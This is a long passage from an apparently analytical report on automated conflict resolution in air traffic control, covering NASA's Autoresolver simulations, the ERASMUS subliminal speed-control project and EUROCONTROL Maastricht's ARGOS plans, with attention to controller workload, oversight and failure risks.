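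Controllers found the turns only "sometimes acceptable". One described the computer turning an aircraft to avoid traffic when the aircraft was already turning back to its route. Another had stopped one aircraft's descent, but the computer still turned the aircraft crossing below it. The researchers had deliberately left out a way to switch the turns off, so controllers who had their own solution could not stop the computer from sending a different one. The same danger arose when IVB995 received two workable clearances from different sources.

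The two programs were also less independent than the concept suggests. Homola and colleagues note that the turns depended heavily on the same conflict detection that supplied the Autoresolver. If the detector missed a conflict, the first program did nothing and the second started late. A safety case therefore could not multiply the two programs' failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

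Prevot and colleagues kept the tools and the division of work the same throughout and left abnormal situations for later research. The simulation therefore shows what happens when the computer misses single conflicts, but no run tested what happens if the computer stops altogether or data link fails with 60 aircraft in a sector.

### What the controllers did

Although the computer kept most aircraft apart, controllers still sent 5,059 of the 7,296 data link clearances, or nearly one a minute in each sector. The Autoresolver sent 1,729 and TSAFE sent 508. Only 393 of the controllers' clearances were purely to resolve conflicts. They sent about 2,000 to meet arrival times and 1,100 to avoid storms, and most of the rest put aircraft back on their routes.

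Workload varied with these tasks rather than with the number of aircraft. With almost the same traffic, controllers rated their mental workload at an average of 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 7 when there were no storms in the sector, and 4.75 when there were. In quiet periods, some called the work "dull and boring" and said they never had to step in. People tend to monitor poorly in these conditions.

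The participants accepted their role, rating it 4.33 out of 5. But a separate ten-point rating of the whole operation fell from 7.15 in the first hour of a run to 6.56 in the third, and more of them called the situation uncontrollable. Losses of separation rose from 10 in the first hour to 12 in the second and 20 in the third. This could reflect fatigue, but traffic was also heavier later in the runs. About 31 per cent of the losses occurred in the first ten or last three minutes of a controller's shift, only somewhat more than the 22 per cent expected if losses were spread evenly over the hour.

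Researchers asked controllers who had found their workload light which tasks they would rather do themselves. Controllers named at least one task on 17 occasions, and 13 of those answers included approving climbs and descents. This preference is sensible given where the losses of separation occurred. Controllers with too much to do mostly wanted the computer to return aircraft to their routes after a turn.

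### Changes after 2010 and the 2012 follow-up

NASA changed the parts that had caused the most trouble. Engineers added a menu that shows which flight levels are free of conflict before the controller picks one, and a function that plans an aircraft's return to its route after a turn. They also built a tool that suggests paths around storms.

In *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, Mercer, Homola and colleagues report a second simulation, from August 2012, that used five sectors of the Cleveland centre. The computer now allowed for 1,500 feet of vertical separation around climbing and descending aircraft instead of 1,000, and checked for aircraft passing within 5.9 miles of each other instead of 5. Controllers could also stop an automatic turn and handle the conflict themselves.

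The participants worked through four stages of automation, with six 40-minute runs in each.

| Stage | Sector maximum | Aircraft with data link | How aircraft received resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | None | The controller worked them out and gave them by radio |
| 2 | 22 | 25% | As before, with a tool for testing a change first |
| 3 | 27 | 50% | The controller could request a computer's proposal, review it and send it |
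| 4 | 36 | 100% | The computer sent them if they were within the limits |

Aircraft lost separation 25 times, 15 of them in stage 3. The other ten losses occurred in the remaining stages, with equal numbers in stages 1 and 4, so each of those two had at most five. Stage 4 had the lowest workload, just under 2 on a six-point scale compared with nearly 3 in the other stages, and the highest acceptability ratings.

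NASA's simulations came closest to comparing controller validation with unchecked clearances in stages 3 and 4. The controller reviewed every resolution in stage 3, while the computer sent most of them by itself in stage 4. Aircraft lost separation at least three times as often in stage 3, although its sectors had a quarter less traffic. Mercer and colleagues suspect that controllers' own instructions created more conflicts in stage 3.

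The comparison doesn't show that validation caused the losses. Half the aircraft in stage 3 had no data link, so the controller had to handle them separately, by radio. The computer sent emergency turns automatically only in stage 4. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so they had the most practice by the last one. A fairer test would give every aircraft data link, keep the traffic and the emergency turns the same, and change only whether a controller had to approve the resolutions.

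Controllers also rated their own awareness of the situation highest in stage 4, at just over 10 on a scale from −5 to 13. This is weak evidence that they knew the traffic well. The score is based on how well people feel they understand the situation and how much attention it demands, so a controller watching a calm screen can score high even after forgetting most of the aircraft.

### Taking over traffic that nobody could have handled

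Prevot and colleagues conclude that, with further improvements, automated separation could routinely allow far more traffic than is possible today. They acknowledge the losses of separation and expect technical and procedural changes to remove most of them. The results support the capacity claim fairly well, because controllers handled arrivals and storms in sectors with two or three times the usual traffic and found the work largely acceptable.

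The sector is limited to 18 aircraft because one controller cannot separate more, so a controller could not take over separating 60 if the automation failed. When asked how easily they could have recognised an imminent conflict without the computer, participants said it would have been "almost impossible". More information or practice for failures would help only a little, because the limit is how much one person can do.

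A rough calculation shows how long the problem would last. If the computer stops while a sector holds 50 aircraft that each need 15 minutes to cross it, and no others enter, the number falls to 18 after about ten minutes. The first few minutes might go better than expected because the Autoresolver would already have resolved most of the conflicts it could foresee.

Late conflicts would be the main danger if the computer failed. In 2010 it detected 361 conflicts with less than three minutes to go, or about 0.6 per sector every ten minutes. If it failed in all eight sectors, controllers would face about five such conflicts in ten minutes, without the software that normally finds them. That figure assumes average traffic and could be higher at peak times. Neighbouring centres would also have to hold or turn away aircraft already heading for those sectors.

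Supporters can answer that the concept relies on automation as the fallback instead of the controller, with TSAFE behind the Autoresolver and TCAS behind both. That design is consistent, and TCAS II likewise does not wait for a controller. But a provider using it cannot count the controller as a barrier in its safety case and has to show that the automation is reliable enough by itself. The simulations are far from sufficient evidence of that. Even if all 1,729 of the Autoresolver's clearances in 2010 had been safe, the true rate could still be as high as 1,700 hazardous clearances per million under the 3/*n* rule. TSAFE, the Autoresolver's backup, was also the weakest part of the system.

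The difficulty is much smaller if the sector stays within its normal maximum. One controller can in principle separate 18 aircraft by hand, but after an hour of watching, they would first have to work out what the computer had been doing. A provider that accepted this limit would give up most of the extra capacity that motivated the concept, but could still use the automation to reduce workload or shorten routes.

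Controllers also need to know when they become responsible for separation. In 2010, all 16 respondents said the controller should be responsible after stepping in, but some added conditions. One wrote that responsibility is "a VERY grey area" if the computer leaves the controller only a minute or two. NASA's rules for the 2012 simulation partly settled this. The controller and computer shared responsibility for separation, but the controller was not accountable for a loss of separation if the computer had never detected the conflict or raised an alert.

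### What became of the concept

NASA continued to study how people and software could share the work. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues had controllers handle about 5 to 20 aircraft that lacked data link while the computer separated the others. In *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team*, Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013) studied how responsibility for a conflict passes between the controller and the software.

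The FAA has not adopted the central idea, and in American domestic airspace a controller still has to send every climb, descent and change of route. By 2006, many American centres were using the software that calculates flight paths for the algorithm, but they used it to schedule arrivals rather than to separate aircraft. NASA has more recently proposed a way of flying in which highly automated aircraft keep themselves apart, which would move the decision from the ground to the aircraft.

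## The ERASMUS project: speed changes the controller does not notice

In NASA's simulations, the controller could at least see what the computer had sent. The European ERASMUS project, which ran from 2006 to 2009, studied instructions that the controller would neither approve nor notice. Up to 20 minutes before two aircraft were due to come too close, a computer on the ground would send one or both crews an instruction to fly slightly faster or slower. The aircraft would pass safely, and the controller would have no reason to think there had been a conflict.

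EUROCONTROL led the project, with partners that included the French air navigation service provider and the avionics manufacturer Honeywell.

### Working inside the controller's margin

Controllers can't predict exactly where an aircraft will be in 15 minutes, so they allow a margin. The *ERASMUS Final Report* (2009) says that controllers saw a risk unless they expected two aircraft to pass at least 15 to 20 nautical miles apart, three or four times the separation minimum. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes this uncertainty as an area where the computer can act by itself.

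Villiers proposed the idea in 2004, according to *A simulation based study of subliminal control for air traffic management* (Chaloulos, Crück and Lygeros, 2010). The paper calls the result "lucky traffic" because the aircraft simply seem to the controller to miss one another. The method is known as subliminal control because the changes are too small for the controller to notice.

Each aircraft sends the ground its predicted path for the next 20 minutes or so. A program called the solver looks for conflicts and for small speed changes that would remove them. It then uses CPDLC to send the crew a time at which to cross a point on their route, and the flight computer adjusts the speed to meet it. A time works better than a speed because the flight computer can then correct for changes in the wind, which would push an aircraft flying at a constant airspeed away from its predicted position.

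The solver could slow an aircraft by up to 6 per cent or speed it up by up to 3 per cent. An aircraft flying at 450 knots could therefore be given a speed between 423 and 463.5 knots. Both limits were below 10 per cent, and the project's experiments suggested that controllers would not significantly notice changes up to that size.

### What 3 per cent achieves in 15 minutes

Suppose IVB995 and DJK0905 are both flying at 450 knots at flight level 360, on tracks that cross at right angles. Each is 15 minutes, or 112.5 miles, from the crossing, so they would arrive together. If IVB995 flies 3 per cent (13.5 knots) faster, after 15 minutes it will be 13.5 × 0.25 = 3.4 miles further along its route than it would have been.

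This is less than the 5-mile minimum, and the aircraft come closer together than 3.4 miles, because DJK0905 is still approaching the crossing as IVB995 leaves it. For two aircraft at nearly the same speed:

closest distance ≈ spacing along the track × cos(θ/2)

Here θ is the angle between their directions of flight. At 90 degrees the cosine is 0.71.

| Speed change | Time before the crossing | Spacing along the track | Closest distance |
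|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft 3% faster | 15 minutes | 3.4 miles | 2.4 miles |
| One 3% faster, the other 3% slower | 15 minutes | 6.8 miles | 4.8 miles |
| One 3% faster, the other 3% slower | 20 minutes | 9.0 miles | 6.4 miles |
| One 3% faster, the other 6% slower | 15 minutes | 10.1 miles | 7.3 miles |

So a 3 per cent change to one aircraft's speed cannot separate a pair on an exact collision course, and changing both by 3 per cent falls just short unless the computer starts earlier. But in most conflicts the aircraft are not on an exact collision course. A pair that would have passed 3 miles apart needs only 2 more miles, which is probably why the project could say that changing both speeds by about 2 per cent would often be enough.

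The formula also shows that the method fails for aircraft flying head-on. When θ is 180 degrees, the formula's cosine term is zero, so changing speed only moves the place where the aircraft meet. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), which studied last-minute collision avoidance, found that speed changes alone could not resolve head-on or overtaking encounters at the same height.

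Timing errors also reduce the spacing. Flight computers of the period could meet a required time to within about 20 seconds, which is 2.5 miles at 450 knots. If one aircraft is 20 seconds late and the other 20 seconds early, the pair can lose 5 miles of spacing along the track. The project's target for future equipment was accuracy to within 5 seconds.

### Conflicts removed, on paper and in the control room

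In one computer simulation without controllers, the solver reduced 4,031 conflicts to 570 (86 per cent fewer) when it recalculated every three minutes, and to 882 (78 per cent fewer) when it recalculated every five. The busiest sectors still averaged about three conflicts an hour.

These runs assumed that every aircraft had the necessary equipment. In 2008 only 14 per cent had even the basic ability to meet a required time. The final report gives the share of conflicts solved with half the fleet equipped as 40 per cent in one passage and 30 per cent in another.

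Controllers may also keep worrying about a conflict after the solver has met its target. That target was a separation of roughly 8 miles, the 5-mile minimum plus an allowance for prediction errors, but controllers wanted 15. The largest permitted speed changes move the pair in the example from a collision course to 7.3 miles apart, and a controller would probably still watch them and might well turn one. Speed changes could more easily take a pair from 10 miles to 15, which removes a worry but not an actual conflict. The 86 per cent therefore overstates how much work would disappear.

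Controllers from the Aix-en-Provence centre tested the idea in real-time simulations. In every condition, they gave fewer clearances with the system on. According to the project's safety analysis, the system resolves about 75 per cent of conflicts. When traffic was 20 per cent above the reference level, controllers rated their workload lower and the situation safer and less difficult with the system on. Researchers also tracked the eye movements of seven controllers, and the changes in where and how long they looked were consistent with a lower workload.

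The final report is less consistent about how large the benefit was. One passage says that workload fell in heavy, complex traffic, but a summary table shows a fall of about 19 per cent in light and moderate traffic and no change in heavy traffic, where relief would matter most. The report also claims that controllers could cope with 70 per cent more traffic, but that figure comes from the simulations without controllers. The same table lists a potential gain of only 5 per cent in the number of flights a sector can handle. The organisations that developed the system also wrote the evaluation, so the smaller figures deserve at least as much attention as the larger ones.

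### The crew as the only human check

Pilots, unlike controllers, knew about the instructions. In a cockpit simulation in June 2008, pilots accepted 79 per cent of the instructions. They took 104 seconds on average to notice, read and process a message, and 95 per cent of replies came within 158 seconds, just short enough for a three-minute cycle.

Pilots were comfortable with speed changes of up to 3 per cent. They rejected 9 of the solver's 22 requests for larger reductions, and some said the requested speed was outside the aircraft's safe range. This weakens the method considerably, because the case in the last row of the table requires a 6 per cent reduction. Some pilots also disliked being unable to negotiate with the controller, who would not have known about the requests.

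### When predictions get worse

The project's simulations relied on very accurate predictions. *The Influence of Uncertainties on Traffic Control using Speed Adjustments* (Granger, Allignol and Durand, 2011) tested what happens when predictions are less accurate. The study used the 8,870 flights that crossed upper French airspace on 17 July 2010, which would have produced 2,305 conflicts without intervention. The solver looked 20 minutes ahead and could change speeds by up to 5 per cent either way, but only for aircraft in level flight or descending. These are the results for a three-minute cycle.

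| Error in ground speed | Error in climb or descent rate | Conflicts left | Aircraft that changed speed | Speed changes ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 144 | 24% | 2,605 |
| 2% | 10% | 173 | 41% | 5,023 |
| 5% | 10% | 347 | 59% | 8,658 |
| 10% | 10% | 872 | 79% | 14,808 |

The solver represents each aircraft as a line that runs from the furthest back it could be to the furthest forward. With a 5 per cent error at 450 knots, that line is 11 miles long after 15 minutes. Longer lines overlap more often, so the solver predicts conflicts between many pairs of aircraft that would never have come close. Granger and colleagues point out that human controllers have the same problem.

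The method still performed well with a 5 per cent error, removing 85 per cent of conflicts, but it had to change the speed of more than half the aircraft to do so. A hidden system that adjusts three-quarters of the traffic will interfere with a controller's work much more often than one that adjusts a quarter.

Chaloulos and colleagues simulated pairs of aircraft in uncertain winds and used a model to score, from 0 to 7, the risk a controller would perceive. Small speed changes kept the score low in several cases, depending on how close the aircraft would have passed and how much time remained. *Subliminal Control* (De Jonge, Mulder and Visser, 2011) extended the method to aircraft approaching an airport, and El Faouzi (2016) helped extend it with optimisation models that leave out random errors.

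### Whether the controller has to know

The first argument for hiding the changes is the work that approving them would take. In the 5 per cent row of the table, controllers would have had 8,658 extra proposals to read in a day, many of them about conflicts in somebody else's sector. They could not have judged most of these proposals. A controller who can't tell whether, in a quarter of an hour, two aircraft will pass 3 miles apart or 8 has no basis for rejecting a speed change of 13 knots. In the earlier model, *d* would be close to zero while *h* would not, much as with altimeter settings.

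Hidden speed changes also leave the controller's plan intact, since the aircraft keeps its route and level. A mistaken change usually has a small effect, shifting the aircraft's position along its route by a few miles over 15 minutes. Controllers also keep looking for conflicts as usual, because they don't know a computer is helping and so have no reason to leave the checking to it.

The main practical objection is that controllers may undo a solution they don't know about. For example, the solver might speed up IVB995 by 3 per cent and slow DJK0905 by 6 per cent so that they pass 7.3 miles apart. Seven minutes later, the controller notices that DJK0905 is a little slow and tells it to resume 450 knots to keep it clear of an aircraft behind. The instruction is sensible, but it reduces the closest distance between DJK0905 and IVB995 to 4.6 miles, so the controller has unknowingly created a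 conflict. This is a milder form of the contradictory clearances described earlier, because about eight minutes remain to fix it.

The project's own experiments showed this risk, and Granger and colleagues expected controllers to resolve conflicts that the solver was already handling. Telling controllers which aircraft are under automatic control causes a different problem. Some who tried a version that showed this feared they would have too few aircraft left that they could safely move. The controllers were split about evenly on whether they wanted the information.

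Not telling the controller about the speed changes also makes it easier to deceive the crew. The project's security analysts found it an unacceptable risk that an attacker might send a false message to cause a conflict, since the controller would not know which messages were genuine. They recommended encryption, and training pilots to question a doubtful sender about their flight. But a real controller could answer those questions and still not know whether the speed message was genuine.

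The system could also stop working. If it had been removing 80 per cent of conflicts, normally leaving a sector with three an hour, the controller would soon face about 15 an hour. The change would be gradual, as with NASA's Autoresolver, but a controller who never sees the system work might take a while to realise that it has stopped. The ERASMUS project warned that controllers' skills could erode while they remained in charge of the hardest problems. It left technical failures and unexpected route changes for later study, and did not settle who would be legally responsible.

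The project's main reply was that nobody loses authority, because a controller can give any clearance at any time and the crew can refuse a speed change. Acting 15 to 20 minutes ahead leaves time to recover, and the wider spacing was meant to reduce the number of aircraft pairs that both the controller and the solver would try to separate. A preliminary hazard analysis found no hazards in the two most severe classes. These replies are fairly convincing for a single mistake in ordinary traffic, but much weaker if a provider has used the system to put more aircraft in the sector than controllers could separate without it.

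Most of the objections concern what the controller doesn't know rather than the lack of approval. A display could show the required time only when a controller selects an aircraft or starts to change its speed. The controller in the example would then have seen why DJK0905 was slow, without having to approve thousands of messages a day. The project's design for 2020 made the automation more visible by adding a list of the remaining conflicts and tools for testing solutions, but the researchers could not yet show that they worked.

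Later European research restored the controller's approval, at least in part. BULATSA's *PJ.10*, a page from Bulgaria's air navigation service provider about a SESAR project, describes a system that recommends interventions to keep aircraft apart, which are "to be confirmed by controllers". The page also lists "nearly automatic conflict dilution" among the supporting functions, which sounds much like ERASMUS.

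## Maastricht's plan to automate simple traffic

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre wants a system called ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System) to issue every clearance for simple flights without a controller's approval, while controllers handle the difficult ones. ERASMUS would not have divided the work by flight this way. It would have adjusted almost any flight slightly without telling the controller.

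Much of Maastricht's traffic is not simple. About 80 per cent of it climbs or descends within the centre's airspace, according to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019). The centre handled 842,259 flights from May to September 2026, or about 5,500 a day (Orban, *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*, 2026).

### Automating whole flights instead of single tasks

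ARGOS began in 2019 as an experimental program for controlling traffic between one and three in the morning. In 2017, the centre had studied its own use of automation. Many people there assumed that automating one human task after another would eventually lead to full automation. The study called this a possible myth, because each further step had brought more problems.

EUROCONTROL therefore compared two paths. On Path A, the computer gradually takes over more tasks for every flight. It begins by helping controllers decide, then makes most of the decisions while people monitor it, and finally works alone. EUROCONTROL considered the middle stage unavoidable, and the experiments on monitoring showed that this stage suits people worst. Maastricht chose Path B, on which the computer works alone from early on, but only in limited conditions that the centre then widens.

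Suppose a sector has 20 aircraft. On Path A, the computer might propose clearances for all 20, and the controller would approve each one. On Path B, the computer might handle eight aircraft from entry to exit, while the controller worked the other 12 in the usual way.

De Rooij compares the two paths to car automation. Adaptive cruise control does part of the driving everywhere, while some self-driving taxis do all of it but only in certain areas. In air traffic control, approving a computer's proposals resembles supervising a trainee, because the controller has to repeat much of the analysis to judge them.

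Path A also has an advantage, because controllers can learn to trust one function at a time. Path B works best when the automated part is physically separate, like an airport train on its own track, but aircraft handled by a computer share airspace with all the others.

Maastricht plans to combine the two paths. Verkade's *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* describes three stages.

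1. ARGOS shows controllers possible solutions and proposes the best path.
2. ARGOS also sends the clearance by data link once the controller has approved it.
3. ARGOS handles basic traffic without supervision and asks for help with situations it cannot manage.

Controllers validate the computer's plans in the second stage, but no longer do so for basic flights in the third. De Rooij objects that having controllers check the plans brings back the supervision that Path B was meant to avoid. For complex flights, a display of the safe options might be better than a finished proposal, because the controller would still have to choose.

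### How ARGOS picks an instruction

Peter Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, presented the main rules in 2023. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, lists these initial requirements:

- fly directly to the point where the aircraft leaves the airspace, if possible;
- climb to the agreed exit level as soon as possible, or descend to it as late as possible;
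- stay inside the sector;
- leave in a workable order with other aircraft using the same exit point;
- keep the solution stable, so that it does not keep changing;
- remain free of conflicts.

The direct route and early climb are preferences, but avoiding conflicts is mandatory. Suppose IVB995 enters at flight level 320 and has to leave at 380. The obvious first option is a direct route to the exit with an immediate climb to 380. If DJK0905 is crossing at 360, that climb may fail the conflict test. ARGOS would then need a less direct option, such as climbing IVB995 to 350 and keeping it there until the two aircraft have passed.

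These preferences usually save fuel, because the aircraft flies a shorter route and spends more time at high levels. They also resemble what a controller would try first, so controllers recognise the result more easily.

Hendrickx also lists more advanced requirements, such as avoiding active military areas and resolving several interactions at once. Another is a machine learning model that predicts speeds and climb rates from details such as aircraft type, airline, airports and temperature. The model could matter a good deal for safety, since most of the conflicts that NASA's computer detected late involved climbing or descending aircraft.

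In 2019 the developers also wanted controllers to be able to ask ARGOS why an aircraft was not yet climbing, whether two selected flights were free of conflict, or what climb rate the program had assumed. A controller reviewing a climb would need to know the assumed rate to judge whether the climb was safe.

### One pair of aircraft under two spacing rules

ARGOS requires more distance between aircraft the further ahead it looks, because predictions become less accurate. The required distances grew between 2019 and 2023.

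| Time ahead | 2019 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles |
| 1 minute | 5.5 | 6 |
| 8 minutes | 6.5 | 8 |

Suppose IVB995 is at flight level 340 and DJK0905 is at 360, both flying at 450 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. If ARGOS cleared IVB995 to 360, it would reach the crossing 9.9 miles ahead of DJK0905. By the formula used for ERASMUS, their closest distance would be 9.9 × 0.71, or 7 miles. If they would be closest in eight minutes, the 2019 rule permits the climb but the 2023 rule does not.

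The extra distance allows for small speed errors. IVB995 covers 60 miles in eight minutes, so if it flies 5 per cent slower than predicted, it ends up 3 miles further back. Its lead falls to 6.9 miles and the closest distance to 4.9, just below the separation minimum. After the same error, a pair that only just met the 2023 rule, with 8 miles predicted, would still be 5.9 miles apart, while a pair that only just met the 2019 rule would be 4.4 miles apart.

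Under the 2023 rule, ARGOS could clear IVB995 to 350, which is 1,000 feet below DJK0905, and check again later. Hendrickx gives only the values in the table, but assuming the required distance falls evenly between eight minutes and one minute before the closest point, 7 miles becomes enough at 4.5 minutes. A 5 per cent speed error from then on would still leave 5.8 miles. IVB995 would reach 360 about three and a half minutes later than it could have, which is a small delay for the extra margin.

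Hendrickx does not explain why the distances grew. Tests may have shown that the predictions were less accurate than the developers had hoped, but this is a guess.

### Which flights are basic

A basic flight, such as one that crosses the sector at a single level far from other aircraft, needs little attention from a controller. A complex flight may have to change level several times through other traffic. Many flights fall between the two. By 2019 the centre had started an experiment and trained a machine learning model to find out what makes a flight basic.

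De Rooij studied a similar question with 15 Maastricht controllers from three groups of sectors. Each controller looked at still pictures of real traffic to which de Rooij had added one flight. They rated how complex that flight was and marked the other aircraft that had affected their rating.

The controllers mostly looked for aircraft that might come close. They marked only 17 of the 4,492 cases in which another aircraft's range of levels did not overlap with that of the added flight. A model trained on their answers found 89 per cent of the aircraft that every controller had marked. The most useful information was the predicted closest distance, followed by whether the levels overlapped.

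The complexity rating itself was much harder to predict. A second model explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Controllers agreed fairly well on the flights at either extreme, so ARGOS might identify very simple flights reliably but still rate the large group in the middle poorly.

Misclassifying a flight as basic would matter more here than in a tool that only gives advice, because the flight would receive clearances without the controller approval it needed. De Rooij recommends leaving doubtful flights with the controller, who loses only a little time if one turns out to be basic. A flight may also stop being basic after it enters the sector. If a storm forces IVB995 off its route, the classification has to change before ARGOS sends the flight another clearance.

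Choosing flights by their distance from other traffic seems better than NASA's limits on the size of a turn or level change, because that distance directly affects the risk.

The plan's main weakness is that automating the easiest flights saves the least work. In a 25-minute sample of traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg, only 12 of 88 flights, or 14 per cent, kept the same level throughout, and controllers already spend little time on such flights. Including flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet raises the share to 36 per cent, but adds more climbs and descents that are difficult to predict.

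Collecting evidence also takes longer when the scope is narrow. If ARGOS handled only 14 per cent of the flights, the 20 months of failure-free traffic calculated earlier for a limit of 2 failures per million flight hours would become nearly 12 years. Each time the centre widened the definition of "basic", it would add flights unlike those already recorded.

### Whether the controller can stay out of the loop

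People are "in the loop" when they know about decisions and take part in them. EUROCONTROL claimed in 2019 that the executive controller does not need to be in the loop for every aircraft at all times, and that this "already happens today". It also claimed that ARGOS could bring the controller back in if necessary.

The first claim is partly reasonable. Controllers cannot look at every aircraft at once, and may leave one alone for a minute while they deal with another. But today they normally know what that aircraft is going to do, because they cleared it themselves or took it over from a colleague. ARGOS could give IVB995 several clearances that the controller had never seen. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that for basic traffic the controller would be "barely in the loop", and rated this part of the design as only moderately centred on people.

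Bringing the controller back in is harder. ARGOS would have to detect that a flight had become too difficult for it to handle, early enough for a controller to understand the situation. A program with wrong data may detect nothing unusual and never alert the controller.

In one of de Rooij's experiments, ten controllers resolved conflicts in simplified still pictures, and then one or two computer-controlled flights appeared that they had not seen before. The time they needed to detect conflicts depended mostly on the number of unseen flights, not on the total number in the sector. The experiment deliberately tested a worst case, since controllers in a real sector would probably have noticed some of the computer's flights. Still, it suggests that a late request to take back eight flights would give a controller far more to work out than a request to take back one.

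The centre also hopes the time saved will allow more simulator training, less routine work and, in Hendrickx's words, "less stress but more traffic". The training could help controllers keep their skills, but more traffic would make a failure harder to handle, as in NASA's simulations.

### Checking what the aircraft does with the instruction

If no controller has approved a clearance, there may be nobody checking that the aircraft follows it. Hendrickx describes four automatic checks that compare an instruction sent by data link with information the aircraft sends back.

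| Instruction | Data from the aircraft | A mistake the check could catch |
|---|---|---|
| New level | The level selected in the cockpit | The crew select 360 instead of 380 |
| New route | The route predicted by the flight computer | The crew accept a route but do not load it |
| New transponder code | The code the transponder sends | The crew enter a wrong digit |
| New frequency | Data from a later version of the data link standard | The crew tune the wrong frequency |

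Controllers can already compare selected and cleared levels themselves. The frequency check would be a bigger advance, because the American initial contact check can miss a crew listening to the wrong frequency.

The route check depends on automatic dependent surveillance–contract (ADS-C). The ground system sets up an electronic "contract" with an aircraft, which sends agreed information from its onboard computer, such as its planned route. Maastricht and the technology company Indra put the service into operation in 2022, according to CANSO's *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world’s most advanced controller-pilot communication system* (2022).

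Few aircraft could use it at first. De Rooij reports that about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights connected to the service in 2024, with 800, or about one in seven, expected in 2026. A European rule will require the equipment on newly built aircraft from 2028, but older aircraft will remain in service for many years. ARGOS would have to leave flights without a connection to controllers or give those flights only changes of level, which it can check in another way.

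Automatic route checks are not yet normal practice. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A fundamental shift away from tactical voice clearances*, current operations use data link mainly for simple clearances and do not automatically check that the ground and the aircraft have the same trajectory. Gander's comparison of oceanic routes is an exception.

Like the American altitude check, the four cannot detect whether the clearance itself was right, so they do not replace the controller's judgement before the message is sent.

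The aircraft's predicted route can help before that point by showing the ground computer where the flight is likely to go. If ARGOS uses that prediction both to plan a clearance and to check the result, an error in it could affect both steps.

### Sharing a sector with the computer

Delft University of Technology ran simulations in which a controller and a computer each handled some of the flights in a sector. The computer used a separate program that followed rules similar to those of ARGOS.

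In de Rooij's first experiment, six Maastricht controllers each worked 90 minutes of simulated traffic over the Netherlands and part of Germany. They could give any flight to the computer and take it back at any time. The computer resolved conflicts between its own flights by changing their levels. The controller had to resolve any conflict between one of the computer's flights and one of their own.

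Flights handled by the controllers made up only 23 per cent of the total flight time, but the controllers issued 51 per cent of the clearances. They often kept a flight for less than a minute, sent it directly to a later point on its route, and then handed it to the computer, which could not give that instruction itself. The workload they reported was not clearly linked to the share of flights the computer handled.

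The controllers also paid less attention to the computer's flights, although they remained responsible for them. One controller was surprised by a short-term conflict alert between one of his own flights and one of the computer's. He had not noticed the computer's flight, shown in blue on the screen, because it came out of "a sea of blue aircraft".

The largest experiment involved 14 controllers and real traffic recorded over Belgium and Luxembourg in September 2023. This time the computer kept about half the flights, and the controllers could not take them back. Each controller worked the same traffic twice, with the flights divided differently each time. One method gave the computer overflights and traffic to and from Amsterdam. The other predicted which pairs of flights would come close to each other and assigned each pair to either the computer or the controller.

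| Result | Divided by traffic flow | Divided by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a short-term conflict alert | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Level clearances by the controller, on average | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who strongly disliked the method | 5 | 0 |

The eight alerts arose mainly when aircraft bound for Amsterdam descended towards a westbound flight that the controller was handling. The computer had kept the Amsterdam aircraft high for as long as possible, as ARGOS is also designed to do by preference. In real operations, a standing agreement requires them to have descended to level 250 ten miles before the exit point. The Delft program did not include this agreement and aimed for that level at the exit point itself.

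The other six controllers anticipated the problem and steered their own flight around it. The eight alerts are therefore good evidence that a missing local rule can cause trouble for many controllers, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in other traffic. An alert also does not mean that the aircraft lost separation.

Dividing flights by interaction avoided this conflict, because both aircraft then had the same controller. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred this method, two preferred the division by traffic flow and three had no preference. It did not make flights significantly shorter. Controllers rated their workload lower with it in the last five minutes, but by then it had left them with fewer flights of their own, so the comparison was not fair.

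Conflicts between the computer's aircraft and the controller's can still arise when an aircraft turns or the weather changes. Suppose the computer is handling DJK0905, which will soon descend through level 320, while the controller has IVB995 cruising at 320. The easiest solution may be to start DJK0905's descent two minutes early. The Delft rules did not let the controller ask for that, so the controller had to move IVB995 instead. Several controllers disliked this and wanted to be able to prompt the computer to start a descent.

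If the computer resolves these conflicts, it might move DJK0905 just as the controller moves IVB995. The two changes could then cancel each other out, like the contradictory clearances from two sectors. De Rooij recommends that the computer act alone only when a simple solution is available, and that controllers be able to hand it other conflicts. The screen would have to show whether the computer or the controller will act. Controllers in the first experiment also wanted to see the computer's planned starting point for each climb or descent, which would let them avoid some conflicts without approving every clearance.

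Verkade later built a program that divides flights between the human controller and the automation as they arrive. It counts how many other aircraft each flight is likely to interact with, and considers how many conflicts each choice would create between the controller's flights and the automation's. In simulations without people, it consistently gave the more complex flights to the controller. Two professional controllers then tried it, moved many flights between the two by hand, and reported low trust in both the program and the automation. Two controllers are too few to show what most would do, but frequent changes would use up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

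All of these simulations were easier for the computer than real traffic would be. De Rooij left out wind, radio calls and automation failures, and the simulated pilots always followed their instructions. The results are more useful for finding problems in the division of work than for estimating how safely ARGOS would control aircraft.

### What Maastricht uses in 2026

ARGOS was still in development in May 2025, when de Rooij completed the Delft research. Hendrickx had shown version 2.19 of the prototype two years earlier. Santurbano, a former director of the centre, said ARGOS would propose conflict-free paths to controllers and might later send some instructions itself. EUROCONTROL's undated *ARGOS Factsheet* calls ARGOS a vision of the centre's next system and gives night traffic as an example of when it might act alone.

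The centre does not appear to have put ARGOS into service since then. In January 2026 its director, Peggy Devestel, still listed automation among the new technologies the centre wanted to explore, according to EUROCONTROL. Some related tools are already in the control room.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Colours in the clearance menu that mark occupied levels | In service since 2020 |
| Route data from suitably equipped aircraft | In service since 2022 |
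| Display of headings and levels free of conflict for the next eight minutes | In service since 2024 |
| ARGOS proposals for the controller to approve | In development |
| ARGOS clearances sent without approval | Planned |
| Automatic division of flights between controller and computer | Tested in simulators |

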